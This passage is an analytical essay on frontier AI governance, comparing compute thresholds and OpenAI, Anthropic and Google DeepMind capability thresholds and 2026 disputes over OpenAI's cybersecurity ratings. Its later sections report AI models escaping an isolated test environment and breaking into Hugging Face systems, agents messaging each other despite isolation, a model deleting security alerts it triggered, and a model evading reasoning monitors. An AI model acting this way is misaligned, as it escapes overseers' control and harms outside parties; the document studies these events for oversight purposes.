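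OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) follows the same division. It covers externally deployed models that meet the Californian or European definition. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and then for the risk that a model gets around its controls. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework does not depend on computing thresholds, so it can cover models that the Governance Framework leaves out, but it is only company policy. Anthropic also has one document for legal compliance and a separate voluntary one.

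The EU goes somewhat further and counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". An internal model that answers customers' emails clearly qualifies. It is unclear whether a model that helps to train the next model does, and this matters because OpenAI used earlier models to supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra.

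### A classified definition

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a federal category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold based on classified tests of hacking ability, and the order does not mention training computation. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

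This solves one problem with the companies' own labels, because the developer doesn't make the decision. But outsiders cannot check the decision, and a model dangerous only in biology would not be covered. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised the voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. Later in September, the White House announced a second order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

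Congress could still override the state definitions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Until such a bill passes, only the state laws have a published numerical threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three such laws, in California, New York and Illinois.

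### Whether computation is the right thing to count

Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argue that the relationship between training computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to be useful. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that improvements in training methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2026 would take about 10^25 by the spring of 2028, and a model as capable as one covered by SB 53 today could fall well below the law's threshold.

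Over time, a fixed computation threshold becomes too low to identify the leading developers, because they use ever more computation and others follow them across it. It also becomes too high to identify dangerous models, because dangerous abilities come to require less computation. California's legislators anticipated this second problem and wrote in the act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

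Thresholds based on training also miss the computation a model does at run time, which can be large for reasoning models because they work through a problem at length before answering. A model with 10^12 active parameters needs about 2 × 10^15 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and a hundred times as many for one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, its largest model, on most of the tests for dangerous abilities, which is good evidence for the critics. The software around a model also affects what it can do, as the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

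The defence of computing thresholds is mostly practical. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who work on AI governance, recommend using a threshold as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of how dangerous they are. A developer can work out the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. Anyone who can see the developer's records can easily check it, and even outsiders can make a fair estimate for the very largest models. For example, 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and OpenAI used more chips than that to pretrain Astra.

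The threshold works well as a filter, and far better than a company's own statement that its model is "not frontier". It fails when there is no other way to cover models that fall below it. The European Commission can designate such a model by name and must adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from January 2027, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify them. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass into law.

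## How capability thresholds are written and judged

Training compute can identify which models deserve a closer look. Companies then decide whether a particular model is dangerous by judging whether it has reached a capability threshold in their safety frameworks. Each company chooses which dangers to cover, defines the thresholds, builds the tests, interprets the results, approves the decision and selects the safeguards. It has discretion at each step, so more precise wording removes only part of the ambiguity.

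### Choosing and defining the danger

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Requiring dangers to be measurable is sensible, but it means that a danger nobody can test for gets no threshold. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its less formal research list, partly because nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting.

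Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. It has none for hacking, the first danger for which OpenAI rated a model Critical. Two companies with identical models could therefore have different duties under their own policies. The choice of scenario can also depend on whom the company is writing for. In the framework it wrote to comply with the law, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it involves at least about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

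Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the levels for misuse depend on whether a model would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The table compares the three companies' wording for two dangers.

| Danger | Company | What the model must do | Words left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Anthropic | Help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon | "significantly", "serious potential" |
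| Weapons | OpenAI (High) | Help such people create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" |
| Weapons | Google DeepMind | Help actors with low to medium resources in reference scenarios | "uplift", "severe scale" |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | "plausible", "substantially attributable" |
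| AI research | OpenAI (Critical) | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "superhuman", "sustainably" |
| AI research | Google DeepMind | Speed up AI progress compared with historical rates | "substantially" |

The vague words in the weapons thresholds all concern how much help is too much. Suppose two novices in a hundred could complete a dangerous task without AI, and three could with it. The success rate has risen by 50%, or by one percentage point, and neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" specifies which figure matters. OpenAI's baseline is firmer because it compares a model with the tools of 2021. Its threshold therefore doesn't rise as better models come out, whereas the one in the White House's definition of a frontier model did.

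The thresholds for AI research contain more numbers, but the numbers differ between companies. If AI progress ran at three times its previous pace, and automation was plausibly the main reason, Anthropic's threshold would probably be met. OpenAI's timing test would not be met, because it requires five times the pace of 2024. Both companies could therefore apply their definitions honestly and tell the public opposite things about the same rate of progress.

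### Tests, judgment and sign-off

No company can test a weapons threshold directly, since that would mean helping novices to build weapons. Testers use proxies instead, such as questions about fixing a failed laboratory procedure. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets "indicative thresholds" for the scores in advance. Where necessary, it follows the tests with "deep dives", which include attacks on the model by human experts and laboratory studies. Google DeepMind similarly sets alert levels on its tests, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical capability level.

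Some of the automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but OpenAI notes that a high score doesn't establish that it has. The final determination "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI needs to be able to discount a score, since a model may have seen the answers during training, but this discretion also means that no score commits the company to a conclusion.

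Results also depend on how hard the testers try. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI rightly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it still has to decide how much more the model might be able to do.

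OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. The company's leaders make the final decisions on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means.

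The last choice is how to judge safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure of the 2025 text but objects that it generally doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The advisory group and the company's leaders could decide that a filter would "sufficiently minimize" the risk whether it stopped 90% of dangerous requests or 99.99%.

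### Biology and the "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that preset capability levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial that it supported didn't settle the question, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

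*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) shows how little even a good trial can settle. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five), a difference that was not statistically significant.

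However, so few participants finished that a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more often than not. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range covers everything from AI making success less likely to AI giving help that most people would call substantial.

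A larger trial would narrow the range, so part of the problem is uncertainty. But it would not settle whether a factor of 1.4 counts as "significantly" helping, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies an amount of help in its threshold. The existing trial also tested models from mid-2025 and reported in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6. This delay is good evidence for the innocent explanation of loose thresholds. The companies could easily have written a precise threshold, such as doubling novices' success rate, but nobody could have told in time whether a new model met it.

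### When a company cannot rule it out

A company that cannot rule out that its model has passed a capability threshold can apply safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined that the model had passed the biological threshold. OpenAI has made similar decisions.

The effect is easiest to see with a noisy test, such as the earlier example with a threshold of 70 and a standard error of 10 points. If the company applies safeguards only when a model scores 70 or more, a model whose true score is exactly 70 goes without them half the time. If the company instead applies safeguards unless it is 95% confident that the true score is below 70, a model goes without them only if it scores below about 54. For a model with a true score of 70, that happens one time in twenty. However, a model with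 a true score of 60, which doesn't need the safeguards, gets them about three times in four.

Applying safeguards until tests show they aren't needed is worthwhile if a missed danger could kill thousands of people and an unnecessary safeguard would only use some computing power and inconvenience a few biologists. This policy also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, because better evidence is the only way to avoid unnecessary safeguards.

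But outsiders learn very little from the phrase. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability might think the chance is 5% or 95%. It never has to explain where the threshold lies, so the next company with a borderline model has no precedent to follow. It also doesn't have to state publicly that it has built something that could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic concedes part of this, saying it had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

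OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold.

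Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen its vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

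OpenAI's definition requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new strategies carried out from start to finish against hardened targets. The examples it published involve only a few kinds of system, so experts had to judge how far the ability would extend to others. OpenAI used this discretion against its own interests, delaying parts of Astra's development and release. Monitoring added to the burden. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The threshold was not the only reason for the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

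A company can more easily conclude that its model may have crossed a capability threshold when it has the required safeguards ready or can build them in a few weeks. Anthropic found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost, but thought that one company might be unable to provide the protections its policy called for at higher levels. Under a policy that promised a pause in that case, saying "we cannot rule it out" about a higher threshold would have had far more serious consequences for the company.

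### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. In the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that only called for more testing, because it had concluded that such abilities did not require ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first considered. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. The same revision stopped specifying tests in advance, reasoning that fixed tests might miss new risks or be triggered too early. Anthropic instead required an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold.

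The old rules were more rigid, but they made failures visible. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which was clear because its policy set a three-month interval. It had also not designed its tests in one area to show the required safety margin, a sixfold gap in computing power between the tested model and a dangerous one. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, which it thought the science could not support. Failures are harder to see when a company instead argues that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

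In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two: AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and AI R&D-5, for one that could dramatically accelerate progress. In the same revision, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it developed models at the level below. That commitment would soon have required it to define the tests for ASL-4, because ASL-3 models were about two months away. In May, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model.

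By February 2026 the lower research threshold was hard to apply. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses, but 16 is a small sample. If one in ten of all researchers had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still have been unanimous nearly one time in five. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, whose duties depended on the answer.

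Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than the previous one. The report included much of the analysis that a crossing would have required.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that it replaced both levels with a single, higher threshold. To reach it, a model would have to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's duty to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks at the lower level.

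The consequences of crossing a threshold changed even more. Anthropic's 2025 policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic would keep its existing protections, but the strongest safeguards became recommendations, and many of its plans moved to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose public goals are not "hard commitments". It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model that could automate AI research, it still commits to delaying its own for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

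Anthropic attributed the loss of its pause commitment to competition, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that, by Anthropic's own account, the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to stop. They were worried about the loss of the pause commitment but came to think the new policy was more honest.

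Anthropic made four more revisions, all smaller, by July 2026. In April, it clarified that the research threshold referred to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling progress. It then gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of its risk reports. In May, it revised its threshold for novel weapons. To meet the current version, a model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes give rough figures, such as "hundreds" for the number of specialists and millions of dollars for the budget of the team the model helps.

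Under version 3.4, of July 2026, AI that only makes up for a slowdown in progress does not cross the research threshold. Suppose AI progress normally multiplies effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better methods, by 9 each year. Doubling that pace would mean two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. Now suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 without AI, and that AI systems doing research restore it to 9. They have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without them, since 3 × 3 is 9, but Anthropic would not count this as a crossing because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

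Anthropic's revisions have made the definitions more precise, as one would expect of a company that is learning. But several changes, including the narrower security standard and the removal of AI R&D-4, also relaxed a requirement shortly before it would have applied. Anthropic gave reasons each time, and its reasons for rewording the thresholds are mostly persuasive. They don't explain why the consequences of reaching a threshold became weaker, which Anthropic openly attributes to its competitors and the lack of regulation.

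### Audits of the wording

Outside researchers have tried to work out what these documents require companies to do. Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, classified OpenAI's wording by whether it demands, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. They found that the framework calls for evaluating only a small minority of the AI risks in a large catalogue maintained at MIT, encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

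The finding about coverage is the least damaging, because OpenAI wrote the framework for extreme harms and deals with other harms elsewhere. It had also dropped the label "Medium" by then, so the finding applies to models below High. The point about the chief executive is more serious. OpenAI's table of thresholds is firm in places, and it tells the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the leaders who would have to follow that instruction can reject the advisory group's recommendations. "Does not guarantee" is therefore fair, although the delays to Astra show that a framework can still affect what a company does.

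METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets extracts from twelve companies' policies side by side. Most of the policies share the same parts, such as capability thresholds, protection against theft of the model, and conditions for stopping deployment. The comparison makes it easy to see what a policy leaves out, but two policies can both have "conditions for stopping" even if one specifies a test and the other only states an aspiration.

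*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the contents of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without any scientific advance. Nearly all of them failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Both assessments came out before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which would probably lose marks for dropping the commitment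 to pause and gain some for the risk reports.

OpenAI argues that it should keep discretion because automated tests are only proxies, and a sound decision must account for how reliable they are. Anthropic argues that a fixed list of safeguards for future models is "overly rigid", and that nobody can yet describe in detail which tests should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It accepts that this creates a problem, since developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

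## The 2026 disputes over OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's discretion to interpret its own thresholds led to two public disputes, both about hacking. In February 2026, critics accused the company of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. In July, they argued that its models had passed the highest threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to stop development. The April 2025 version of the framework applied during both disputes, so its text can be compared with what the company did.

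### February: GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

Under the framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) reports that this programming model was the first to pass the company's preset scores on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for High, and treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

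OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent to be rated High. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the improvement was only about three attempts out of 102. The gain was clearer in simulated networks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight.

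The framework's table of thresholds lists risks and safeguards in separate columns. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, and had therefore broken California's SB 53.

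OpenAI denied both claims, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it called its own wording "ambiguous". It argued that the safeguards were required only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

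The disputed condition, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", begins a sentence in the risk column. In that sentence, OpenAI warns that a model able to get past its sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its control of all other risks.

A reasonable argument supports OpenAI's reading. Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how the associated risk could come about. If misalignment is dangerous only in an autonomous model, a model without autonomy would not need safeguards against it.

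The text as a whole favours the Midas Project, though. The safeguards column has its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", and autonomy isn't one of them. If the cybersecurity entry applied only to autonomous models, as OpenAI reads it, it would also be almost redundant, because a separate table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models with long-range autonomy that are High or Critical in any tracked category. On the Midas Project's reading, the cybersecurity entry covers every model with High hacking ability, while the other rule extends the protection to autonomous models that are High in biology or self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the commentary from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, also treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

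OpenAI's framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of five arguments for showing that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. The company could therefore have accepted the Midas Project's reading and made this argument in a safeguards report, which would also have had to assess the remaining risk. Instead, it cited the lack of autonomy as a reason the requirement did not apply.

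OpenAI may have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. But the system card describes "improved long-horizon autonomy", and in one simulated network the model deleted the security alerts it had set off. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that the model's progress might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment.

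OpenAI's position is weakest in its use of different burdens of proof. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because tests had not demonstrated it. Yet the two abilities overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate whole attacks, and it defines long-range autonomy roughly as the ability to carry out such an attack without human direction. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both abilities, the safeguards would have been required on either reading, at least for large-scale internal use.

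Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the model's safety report, but it did not amend the framework. In May, when it published its separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but it still had not changed the disputed entry.

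### July: whether the Hugging Face models were Critical

In early July, two OpenAI models, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, escaped an isolated environment during an internal hacking evaluation. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. The research model did most of this, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

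Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two tests. The first requires a model with tools to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, using working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the system's makers don't yet know about. The second requires a model to devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

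Several experts thought the models had probably reached OpenAI's Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this, but he saw room for doubt in the phrase "all severity levels", which might require a model to gain deeper control of an operating system than the incident had shown.

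The other words in the exploit test are also hard to apply. The models compromised systems at two organisations, which may not count as "many". Hugging Face hosts AI models, so its systems may not be "critical" in the way a hospital's are. The models escaped OpenAI's attempt to contain them, which could mean that they were very capable or that the environment was poorly "hardened". According to the Japanese report, agents meant to be isolated from one another had also exchanged messages. The threshold refers to what "a model" can do, and OpenAI did not specify whether that includes a group of agents working together.

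The strategy test is easier to meet because it doesn't mention "many" systems or severity levels. The risk column helps explain "novel" by giving operations with new zero-days as an example, and Nolan reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw. The models had been given a test to complete and worked out the rest themselves. The main remaining doubt is over "hardened", and the critics had the better argument on the strategy test. The risk column also lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the systems a Critical model might attack. The column supported a broad reading of the threshold in July, although OpenAI had used it in February to narrow its duties.

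Fortune asked OpenAI whether the models met the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not answer, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and on 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. This implies that OpenAI had not designated the research model as Critical, but it did not explain why in either post.

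The February dispute came up again when Johnston argued that the model that broke into Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer explain the missing safeguards by saying its models lacked it. In August OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, and had not covered every use of models with tools. It later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. Its research environment was therefore less well protected than those products. Even the Midas Project's reading of the framework might not have closed this gap, because OpenAI could argue that an evaluation isn't a "large-scale internal deployment".

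### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and announced this the next day. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. For a Critical model, the framework's safeguards column requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

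| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | Additional safeguards during development if it forecast that Astra would reach Critical |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller runs | The same |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | The same |
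| 1 September | Declared that Astra met the Critical threshold | A halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

If the duty to halt began only when OpenAI declared the threshold met, the company kept its promise, because by 1 September it considered its safeguards sufficient and had no reason left to stop. But Astra had its abilities before the announcement. If it already had them on 7 August, the text required a halt, and OpenAI stopped only part of the work. In February, OpenAI had applied the High safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out High, but in August it did not fully halt work even though it could not rule out Critical.

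OpenAI could reply that its stricter security requirements were the Critical standard, in which case it would have been right to pause the work that fell short of them and let the rest continue. But the framework is inconsistent about what has to happen before development resumes. According to its table, OpenAI only has to have "specified" the safeguards, which it could do by writing them down. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so they would have to be working. On 18 August, OpenAI had defined its new requirements but was still putting them into practice.

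It is also unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". However, the two-week pause followed the incident, and if it began soon afterwards, it ended before OpenAI reached any conclusion about Astra.

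OpenAI's monitoring of all Astra's work with tools clearly did follow from the decision of 7 August, as did its strictest security requirements.

### Whether the threshold worked

Without a named threshold, OpenAI would have had no obvious occasion to warn the public about a model it had not released. It also accepted delays and extra costs and strengthened its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Both models ran without their production safeguards.

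OpenAI also declared the threshold met on evidence from only a few kinds of system, although a company looking for an excuse not to could have argued that a few kinds did not count as "many". Astra's full control of an operating system was close to what Johnston thought "all severity levels" might require.

The argument against OpenAI's handling of Astra is that the company decided what reaching Critical would require only after the model had probably reached it. The framework's table refers to appendices that describe the standard required for High, but for Critical it only requires OpenAI to halt until it has specified a standard. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its announcement on 1 September 2026 still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI was therefore deciding what Critical required while judging whether Astra's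 safeguards were good enough. It released the model 27 days after saying that it could not rule out Critical.

Outsiders had no published standard to compare the results with. Refusing 91.5% of the attempts means about one in twelve got past that layer of protection, and readers cannot tell whether the other layers made this acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed it to evade the systems that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that this happened mostly under instruction and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. These points may well justify the release, but a standard written beforehand could have specified how much loss of monitoring was too much.

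OpenAI could not have written a detailed standard years earlier, since nobody knew what a Critical model would be like. But it had six months to write one between its first model rated High in cybersecurity and its warning about Astra, and the July incident showed where its protections were weak. The threshold led to the disclosure and the additional monitoring, but there is much less evidence that it constrained OpenAI, which chose the standard, judged its own compliance and set the release date.

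There is also some dispute about who did the assessing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December. Its safety news page listed none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and OpenAI's later posts describe its practices without redefining the thresholds. High and Critical therefore keep their 2025 definitions, including the terms "many" and "all severity levels" and the disputed sentence about autonomy.

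Less depends on those definitions under two newer OpenAI documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says OpenAI is working on a framework for this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. As the Japanese report explains, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

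These rules would have covered the research environment in July whatever label the models had. Under them, OpenAI still makes the judgment itself, but it decides whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough rather than whether the model is Critical.

A later pause shows how this can work without a capability threshold. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In August, OpenAI had written that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. It is unclear whether this alert was top priority,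 but outsiders can at least compare the response with the published time limit. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

OpenAI has also proposed thresholds at which every AI developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building more capable models. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet specified the threshold for this check or what a developer would have to do to pass.

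## What the law does with loose wording

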